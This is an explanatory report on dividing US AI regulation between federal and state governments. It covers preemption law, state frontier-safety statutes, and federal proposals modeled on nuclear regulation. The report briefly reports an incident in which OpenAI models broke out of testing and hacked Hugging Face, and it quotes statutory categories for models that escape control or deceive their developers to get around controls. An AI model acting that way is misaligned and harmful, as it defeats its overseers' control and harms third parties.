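# Dividing AI regulation between federal and state governments: frontier safety and the nuclear model

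## Preemption and the AI laws now in force

Congress and the states can both regulate artificial intelligence in the United States, and so far the states have done most of it. Congress could change that through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Proposals differ over how much state law to displace. One is modeled on nuclear power regulation, in which the federal government alone regulates radiological safety and the states keep authority over need, cost and land use. A nuclear-style split for AI would give the federal government exclusive control over catastrophic risk from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and leave harms to consumers, children and workers to the states.

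A single product shows why it is hard to decide which AI rules the federal government may write and which the states may write. Suppose a company in California trains a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which could kill people anywhere. The company also uses the model to run a chatbot that children in Ohio confide in. One change in training might make the model both less useful to the weapon-maker and safer for a distressed twelve-year-old, so a rule about either problem may turn out to be a rule about how the company builds the model.

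### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." A valid federal law therefore overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a conflict. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023), a Congressional Research Service legal analysis, sorts conflicts into three kinds and stresses that all of them depend on what Congress intended.

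In express preemption, Congress writes a provision into the statute to override state law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, for example, supersedes state laws that "relate to" the employee benefit plans it covers.

Courts can infer field preemption without an express statement in the statute when federal regulation is so pervasive that Congress seems to have left no room for the states. Field preemption invalidates even state rules that agree with federal law. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to fail to carry immigration papers, even though federal law already required people to carry them.

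Conflict preemption applies in two situations. In the first, a party cannot obey both laws. Federal rules require makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label, so in 2011 the Supreme Court threw out state-law suits that faulted generic makers for not strengthening their labels. In the second, a party can obey both laws, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The Court found such an obstruction in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where a state-law suit over a missing airbag would have undone a federal rule that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of restraints.

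Statutes that preempt often contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. The 1974 benefits statute has one for insurance, so states still regulate insurers that sell to benefit plans. But a savings clause does not always protect the state laws it appears to cover. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one for common-law liability, and the airbag suit still failed.

Congress can also choose how far a federal rule binds the states. A federal minimum lets states set stricter rules but not weaker ones. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. A federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) gives the example of medical devices, for which states may not impose requirements that differ from the federal ones. Bullock adds that this broad ban on state rules accompanies a very elaborate federal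 regime.

Congress can legislate only under a power granted by the Constitution. States need no such grant because they hold a general authority, the police power, to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare. They still use much of this authority over electricity, even though Congress has legislated there. Federal regulators control interstate wholesale sales, while states and localities license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines.

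Courts apply a presumption against preemption out of respect for that authority. When Congress legislates on a subject that states have traditionally regulated, courts hold that it displaced state law by implication only if that was its "clear and manifest purpose." The presumption helped a Vermont musician who lost an arm to a badly labeled drug keep her verdict in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The Supreme Court narrowed the presumption in 2016, when it declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause. If Congress passes an AI law with such a clause, the fate of state AI laws will probably depend on the clause's wording.

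### Three state laws on frontier safety

Three states have laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and the legislature rewrote it in early 2026. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) became law on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

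All three use the same test for who is covered. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also common to the three, almost word for word. In the copy of the California statute kept by a legislative archive, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

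- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count, nor does lawful activity of the federal government. The definition therefore covers the weapon in the opening example but not the chatbot's effect on a child in Ohio, which, however grave, does not reach the numerical thresholds.

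A large developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) from theft, and how it manages risk from models it uses only internally. It must follow this framework. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another schedule. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

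None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California's attorney general can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the company wrote the framework. The same is true in the other two states. These are transparency laws with a safety purpose, and that combination will matter when courts decide what kind of law they are.

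Incident reporting covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that escapes without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer does not have to be reported. This gap became a practical concern in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed, after the company's models broke out of testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

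The states part ways on deadlines, auditing and protection for employees.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois AISMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
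| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois audit requirement is the largest addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents it needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must assess whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to judge whether the model is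 safe.

California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and they require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Both states limit these protections to staff whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Everyone in New York has to do the same, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

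Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in these laws, and the sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's maximum was originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a compute-based threshold for large developers with California's revenue test. Hochul had signed the first version only after the legislature agreed to changes. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale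 models without adequate specificity."

So in December 2026 only California's law is in force. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the staggered dates. California's rules may change too. The state has added a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a registry for anyone who audits AI, although neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

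All three legislatures wrote their statutes expecting eventual federal action. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York each let a state agency designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, after which a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following the federal rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still requires developers to send the state a copy of each report. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal regime can satisfy the whole Act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits as strict as the state's. California and Illinois have also barred their own cities from regulating the same subject, so their legislators evidently see the case for a single set of rules, at least within their own state.

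### The rest of state AI law

Few of the AI measures states have adopted concern frontier safety. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, including study commissions and rules for government's own use of AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in California that year. These totals don't measure the burden on companies. In late 2025, Bullock believed that most state AI bills never pass and that the laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers.

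Most of the laws that touch private companies fall into a few types.

**Companion chatbots and minors.** California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has a similar law without the special rules for minors. Ohio could pass this sort of law for the children in the example.

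**Hiring and workplace decisions.** Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell workers when they use it in employment decisions. Connecticut requires employers that file mass-layoff notices to say whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

**Deepfake laws** are the most widespread state AI laws. By the end of 2025, nearly every state had some law against deceptive synthetic images, audio or video, usually aimed at sexual imagery or election content.

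**Consumer disclosure.** An early Utah law requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer asks. Certain licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked.

Behind all of these stand generally applicable laws, such as ordinary negligence and consumer fraud, which never mention AI and apply to it anyway.

### What the federal government has done

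Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, but some narrower federal laws apply to the example. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits what the chatbot's operator may collect from children under 13, and federal criminal law forbids making biological weapons. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, and in September it signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, but neither displaces any state law. No federal AI law currently prevents California from demanding the company's safety framework or Ohio from legislating for its own children.

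Congress came close to removing much of that state authority without putting anything in its place. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions. Bullock recounts that supporters in the Senate renamed it a "temporary pause," cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

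The margin overstates the hostility to preemption. After a compromise collapsed the night before, Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's leading advocate, joined almost everyone else in voting to strip it. The vote does show that a broad ban on state law with no federal rules attached could not win a majority. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill and failed.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025, titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to sue over state AI laws. The Commerce Department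 was to list the state laws it finds most onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

The first court test involved a law about discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to make disclosures and mitigate risks for "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, schooling or medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, arguing among other things that an AI model is protected expression. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) identifies this as the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation.

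The Justice Department alleged that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause, not that a federal AI policy overrode it. According to the department, the law pushes companies to consider race and sex in order to avoid unintended disparities, while excusing discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument could work against an anti-bias statute, but it doesn't obviously apply to SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a safety plan and treats nobody differently by race or sex.

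The court did not rule on the Constitution in the first round. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked it to suspend its deadlines because state legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that his order shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a decision on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The replacement bill, SB 26-189, dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when xAI sued, so the lawsuit may not have caused these changes.

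### Why an executive order does not preempt state law

The president cannot displace state AI laws just by signing an order, which is probably why the Justice Department turned to the Equal Protection Clause. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and courts have extended it to regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. Since preemption depends on the intent of Congress, a president's instruction to his own officials cannot preempt state law unless a statute or the Constitution gives him the power to do so. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to give effect to an international judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas, even though presidential power is usually strongest in foreign affairs.

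Assigning preemption to an agency does not solve the problem, because a Federal Communications Commission rule can override state law only within the commission's statutory authority. In 1986, the Supreme Court stopped the commission from overriding state rules on how telephone companies depreciate equipment when setting in-state rates. The commission's authority is over communications, so a rule on how companies test AI models for weapons risk would need some basis in that authority. Withholding broadband money would pressure states without overriding their laws, so even if the courts allow it, a state willing to go without the money can keep its law.

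## The case for exclusive federal control of frontier safety, on the nuclear model

Only Congress could give the federal government sole charge of frontier safety, and the law it wrote for nuclear power shows what such a statute might look like.

### From federal monopoly to divided authority

Before 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly because Congress worried about its military uses. No private company ran a reactor that a state could have regulated, so there was no regulatory authority to divide.

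Congress ended the monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build, own and operate power reactors, but only with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission also controlled who could possess or transfer nuclear material. States kept their usual authority over the generation, sale and transmission of electricity, but Heflin recounts that Congress envisaged no significant role for them in nuclear matters.

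The current division of authority dates from a 1959 amendment, codified at 42 U.S.C. 2021. Subsection (b) lets the commission sign agreements that transfer regulation of some radioactive materials to a state, but not of enough fissile material to start a chain reaction. Subsection (c) requires the commission to keep its authority over the construction and operation of reactors, and over the disposal of any material it considers too hazardous to leave to the states. Subsection (k) leaves intact the states' authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards."

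Under subsection (k), a state's power to regulate a reactor depends on its purpose. Read literally, the subsection lets a state refuse a reactor because it would cost too much, but not because it might leak. A state also may not set stricter radiation limits than the federal government. Minnesota tried to set tighter limits on a plant's radioactive releases than the federal license did, but a federal appeals court struck them down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed without writing an opinion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing a few years later, after Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission.

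In the 1959 amendment, Congress enlarged the states' role by giving up part of a federal monopoly, and a federal licensing agency was already at work. In an AI version, Congress would instead end existing state laws in favor of a regulator that does not yet have any power to regulate.

### *Pacific Gas* and the states' power to refuse

California tested the division in 1976. Its legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. No such method existed. The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that a ban prompted by nuclear waste was a safety rule, whatever the state called it.

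California gave an economic reason for its law. Nuclear plants store used fuel in pools of water on site. If there is nowhere to send the fuel afterwards, the pools fill up, and the owner may have to shut the plant early or pay disposal costs that nobody can estimate in advance. Customers would pay much of that through their electricity rates, which the state regulates. A state assembly committee had described the waste problem in these terms before the law passed.

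The utilities had reason to be suspicious. The month the law passed, Californians rejected a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power on safety grounds. Legislators had written the law partly as a milder alternative to that measure.

The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, accepted the economic reason and declined to look for another motive. He explained that such a search would be unreliable, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It would also be pointless, because a state could block any new plant by finding that it did not need the electricity or that the plant would cost too much. The Court postponed ruling on a challenge to a companion rule on temporary fuel storage, because nobody yet knew how the state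 would apply it.

White also identified two kinds of state law that federal law would displace. One is a moratorium based on safety concerns, because the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety. The other is state regulation of how a plant is built or run, even if the state's reason is unrelated to safety. California's law fell into neither category, but later nuclear cases have depended on both.

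Finally, the utilities argued that Congress wanted nuclear power to grow and that California was obstructing it. White agreed that Congress wanted growth, but not regardless of the consequences. He wrote that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons," and that it could amend the statute if it disliked the result.

No company has started building a commercial reactor in California since then. The federal government decides whether a reactor is safe, but a state can still refuse to allow one. Anyone who recommends the nuclear model as a way to stop states from obstructing AI needs to account for this veto.

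### Why frontier safety might belong to Washington alone

In some respects the case for exclusive federal authority is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power. A reactor sits in one state and supplies much of its electricity nearby, so a state that regulates it heavily bears most of the burden itself. A frontier developer, however, trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California makes the company retrain the model, people in Ohio get the retrained version too, although they never voted for California's legislators. If two states made contradictory demands, the company would have to produce two versions of a model that is extremely expensive to train, or leave one of the states.

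Catastrophic harm also crosses state lines. A state considering a safety rule would suffer only part of the harm from a pandemic that began with a model's help, and only part of the harm from delaying a useful model. It may therefore regulate too little or too much, and only Congress answers to everyone affected.

Secrecy is another argument for federal control. To test whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details matter and are hard to obtain, and the federal government classifies many of them. Illinois cannot give its auditors security clearances, but the national laboratories already employ people who have them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants those laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks and weapons development, according to *US Senate negotiators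 consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

The most developed argument concerns administrative capacity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two. Serious regulation might then be necessary, and it would almost certainly have to be federal. The federal government has orders of magnitude more regulatory expertise and resources than the states, and only it can realistically run high-stakes security projects. But an agency cannot become competent at such work in a few months, so the paper concludes that Congress should begin building one before it is needed.

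Shortly before Bullock wrote, on June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock objects that officials were caught by surprise and had to improvise, using powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and offering the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order.

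Bullock draws a more specific comparison with Illinois, whose new law, AISMA, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence." The law doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write rules defining those phrases. AI companies also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Bullock expects standards to fall until only the possibility of a lawsuit discourages a company from hiring an auditor who will approve anything. He considers the law well drafted, but he thinks Illinois cannot run a complex technical program for companies based in other states.

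A federal agency with rulemaking power could set minimum standards for AI companies' safety frameworks and audits. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026 that Bullock reviewed, would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing and standards body. The center could have licensed auditors, revoked their licenses, written rules on conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for an audit.

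This is a good argument for having a federal regulator, but a weaker one for making it exclusive. A competent federal audit would be just as competent if Illinois kept its own. Anyone who wants to end the state's audit has to show that it does some harm. It would add cost and give more people access to sensitive documents, but the better objection is that it could undo a federal decision. If a federal agency finds that a model's benefits justify its remaining risk, and a state then orders further precautions, the state has overruled the agency. White saw the same conflict in *Pacific Gas*, where a state's judgment that nuclear power was not safe enough would contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could go ahead.

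Bullock does not want broad preemption. He concluded that GAAIA would do more harm than good as written, because it preempted state laws on model development far beyond the ones it replaced. He would accept a trade in which the states gave up only their laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting. He also doubts that the Commerce Department would make the work a priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Even so, Bullock thinks creating the legal powers might be worthwhile, because officials could use them once events changed their minds.

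### Where the comparison is weak

Under a nuclear-style split, a federal frontier regulator would have exclusive control over catastrophic risk from AI, as the NRC does over the radiological safety of nuclear plants. States would regulate harms to consumers, children and workers, as they do the need for nuclear plants, their cost and their land use.

Some of these parallels are weak. A reactor stays at a fixed site, and nobody may build or run one without a federal license, so the NRC knows every plant it regulates and can send inspectors there. An AI model is a set of files that its developer can run in several data centers at once and retrain after release. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can alter the model too. Developers also do not need a federal license to train a model, so there is no single federal decision that states could be required to defer to.

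Radiation is also a single physical hazard that instruments can measure. The NRC limits the dose that a plant's operations may give a member of the public to one millisievert a year, and the operator can check whether it has complied. No instrument measures catastrophic risk from AI, which state laws define by the size of the disaster and by several different ways it could happen, from advice on weapons to theft by an unsupervised model.

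The harms left to the states are harder to fit to the nuclear model. Electricity prices and radiation are different kinds of concern, even if a single problem like nuclear waste can raise both. But a chatbot that encourages self-harm is a safety problem, and it differs from a catastrophe largely in the number of people hurt at once. A hundred deaths in separate incidents would fall short of the threshold in the state laws and remain a matter for the states, even if preventing them meant changing how developers train their models.

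States would probably keep some version of California's veto as well. Frontier training needs enormous data centers, and states control much of the law on land use and electricity supply. A state could refuse a data center on the grounds that it would raise electricity bills, even if its legislators were privately worried about AI risk.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is one of two proposals from 2026 that come close to a nuclear-style split. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, reworking part of their GAAIA draft. The sponsors narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of consultation, according to a Trahan release archived by Capitol Releases. They wanted a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk that would, according to Obernolte's office, "prevent a patchwork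 of state regulations."

The bill is based heavily on the state laws it would displace. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as theirs. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly compliance audits, as in Illinois, and all frontier developers would report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill is stricter in some places. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in California's law. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

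The greatest change concerns "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every six months, the auditor would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, a question that no state law addresses.

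Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could revoke the license of an auditor that missed inadequate safeguards. Licensed auditors would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Bullock saw the threat of a lawsuit as the only check on a lax auditor in Illinois. The Act would remove most of that threat and rely on the power to revoke licenses instead.

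A developer could apparently reject its auditor's recommendations, because the bill penalizes a company for failing to hire an auditor or answer the auditor's report but lists no penalty for declining the advice. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending its development, release or internal use. The first order could usually last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, for willful violators, up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If that had been the law in June, officials could not have cited such a risk as the reason for withdrawing Fable 5 under export controls.

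Section 9 contains the preemption clause. It applies to three "Covered Subject Areas": disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and incident reports to government. No state could adopt or enforce a law in these areas "that imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers." States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
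- regulate how businesses and individuals deploy and use AI, provided the rules put no substantive duties on developers about developing, training, evaluating or releasing models;
- protect minors from harms that arise from using AI, including through rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls; and
- govern their own purchase and use of AI.

These exceptions leave the states much of the authority they would have under a nuclear-style split. The federal side follows the nuclear model less closely. Congress defined the nuclear field by a hazard, so a state may not regulate reactor radiation by any method, whereas Section 9 lists methods of regulation. It does not clearly displace a state law that requires every frontier model to have a shutdown switch, or one that bans the release of models that can design pathogens, because neither law concerns disclosure, auditing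 or incident reporting. A developer challenging such a law would probably have to argue that it obstructs the federal scheme.

Section 9's category for incident reports is not limited to catastrophes or frontier models. It includes any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model." Section 9 might therefore preempt a state law requiring chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users, though the exception for minors would save a version limited to children. It is also unclear whether a court would consider California's duties "new," as Section 9 uses the word, because they already bind developers. Section 9 has no end date, whereas GAAIA's preemption would have lapsed after three years.

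States would still help enforce the federal Act. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers for violating the Act, although a suit by the US attorney general would take priority. Illinois, for example, could no longer write its own rules on frontier audits but could sue a company for breaking the federal ones. States have no comparable power to enforce federal rules on reactor safety.

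The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In September, LegiScan still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with an additional referral to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

### The Senate draft

The other proposal might be closer to the nuclear model. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. According to the Senate aides and others who spoke to Rozen, the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

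The negotiators also discussed ways to enforce the duty of care, including letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Unlike the existing state laws, a duty of care would let someone other than the developer decide whether its precautions were good enough.

The power to block a release resembles a reactor license more closely than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do, because the government could act before a model reached the public. The preemption also sounds more like the 1959 amendment, because states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A clause organized by hazard could displace the pathogen law that Section 9 seems not to cover. But much depends on the wording, which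 the senators had not published as of mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, and Cantwell was pressing for the national laboratories. The choice matters because the federal government needs test results it can trust if it is to have the only say on whether a model is safe.

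Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told them that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act, like any other bill, will lapse if Congress has not passed it when that session ends in early January 2027.

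## The case for dividing model development from use

A nuclear-style split sorts state AI laws by the kind of harm they address. Under the main alternative, a development-use split, the federal government would regulate how companies build models, and the states would regulate how businesses and individuals use them. Only the federal government could then regulate how the California company in the opening example trains its models, whether the concern was a biological weapon or a distressed child. Ohio could still regulate the chatbot that its children talk to.

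### Why training might need a single regulator

Another part of the case for a nuclear-style split is that one state's rule about training binds the whole country. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), his testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, makes this point and adds that no laboratory can afford 50 training runs. The argument applies whatever the rule's purpose. If companies could comply with a Colorado rule against biased hiring only by retraining, that rule would bind people in Ohio as surely as a California rule against bioweapons. Anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to give the federal government all regulation of training, not just the part that concerns catastrophes.

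*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is an awkward precedent for Frazier. The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Frazier answers that the pork law left the product unchanged, whereas a model trained to one state's requirements differs from a model trained to another's. A farmer can also raise some pigs by California's rules and sell the rest elsewhere, but training separate models for different states would be expensive for a laboratory. Congress can regulate interstate commerce without waiting for courts to rule on this distinction.

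Misuse is more often local. If an Ohio landlord uses a model to reject tenants because of their race, the landlord, the tenants and the courts are all in Ohio. Frazier would have states police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for the AI they buy and require disclosures in particular settings. At the same hearing, Thierer (2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*) proposed that Congress override state rules on frontier laboratories and models, as well as state requirements for bias audits. States would punish harmful uses after the fact under their general laws. Thierer, who works at the free-market R Street Institute, acknowledged that Congress might also let states regulate some parts of development.

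Some Democrats also worried about conflicting state rules. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors, including New York's Kathy Hochul, who had said a week earlier that different rules in different states were no model for inspiring innovation. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act three months later.

Whether a state regulates a model's development or its use is only a rough guide to how far the rule reaches. California's SB 53 regulates developers, but publishing a safety framework does not by itself change what a model does in Ohio. A rule about use can affect the whole country if a large state's penalties lead a developer to retrain its model. But companies can meet some local rules by adding a filter for customers in one state, which costs far less than retraining.

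### Ball's draft statute

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a limited version of the split in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Developers that had at least 25 million monthly users and products that minors might foreseeably use would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave, with an annex on protecting minors. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

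In exchange, for three years states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Even in those areas, Ball would displace only rules on "model development, training, evaluation, or release." Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has much the same structure and some of the same wording but covers different subject areas.

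Ball's list nearly reverses a nuclear-style split. A state could keep a law requiring every frontier model to have a shutdown switch, because such a law falls into none of the four areas. But the state could not tell developers to train chatbots to avoid worsening depression. SB 53 would probably be vulnerable because it mandates disclosure, even though it is aimed at catastrophes. Ball expects much of the regulation to come from lawsuits, because he thinks ordinary negligence law adapts to a new technology better than fixed rules or licenses do.

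### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20, is a four-page set of recommendations to Congress. The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." It would place three limits on the states:

- They could not regulate how companies develop AI, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security.
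- They could not unduly burden the "use of AI for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI."
- They could not penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models."

States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning power over AI infrastructure and their rules for government's own use of AI.

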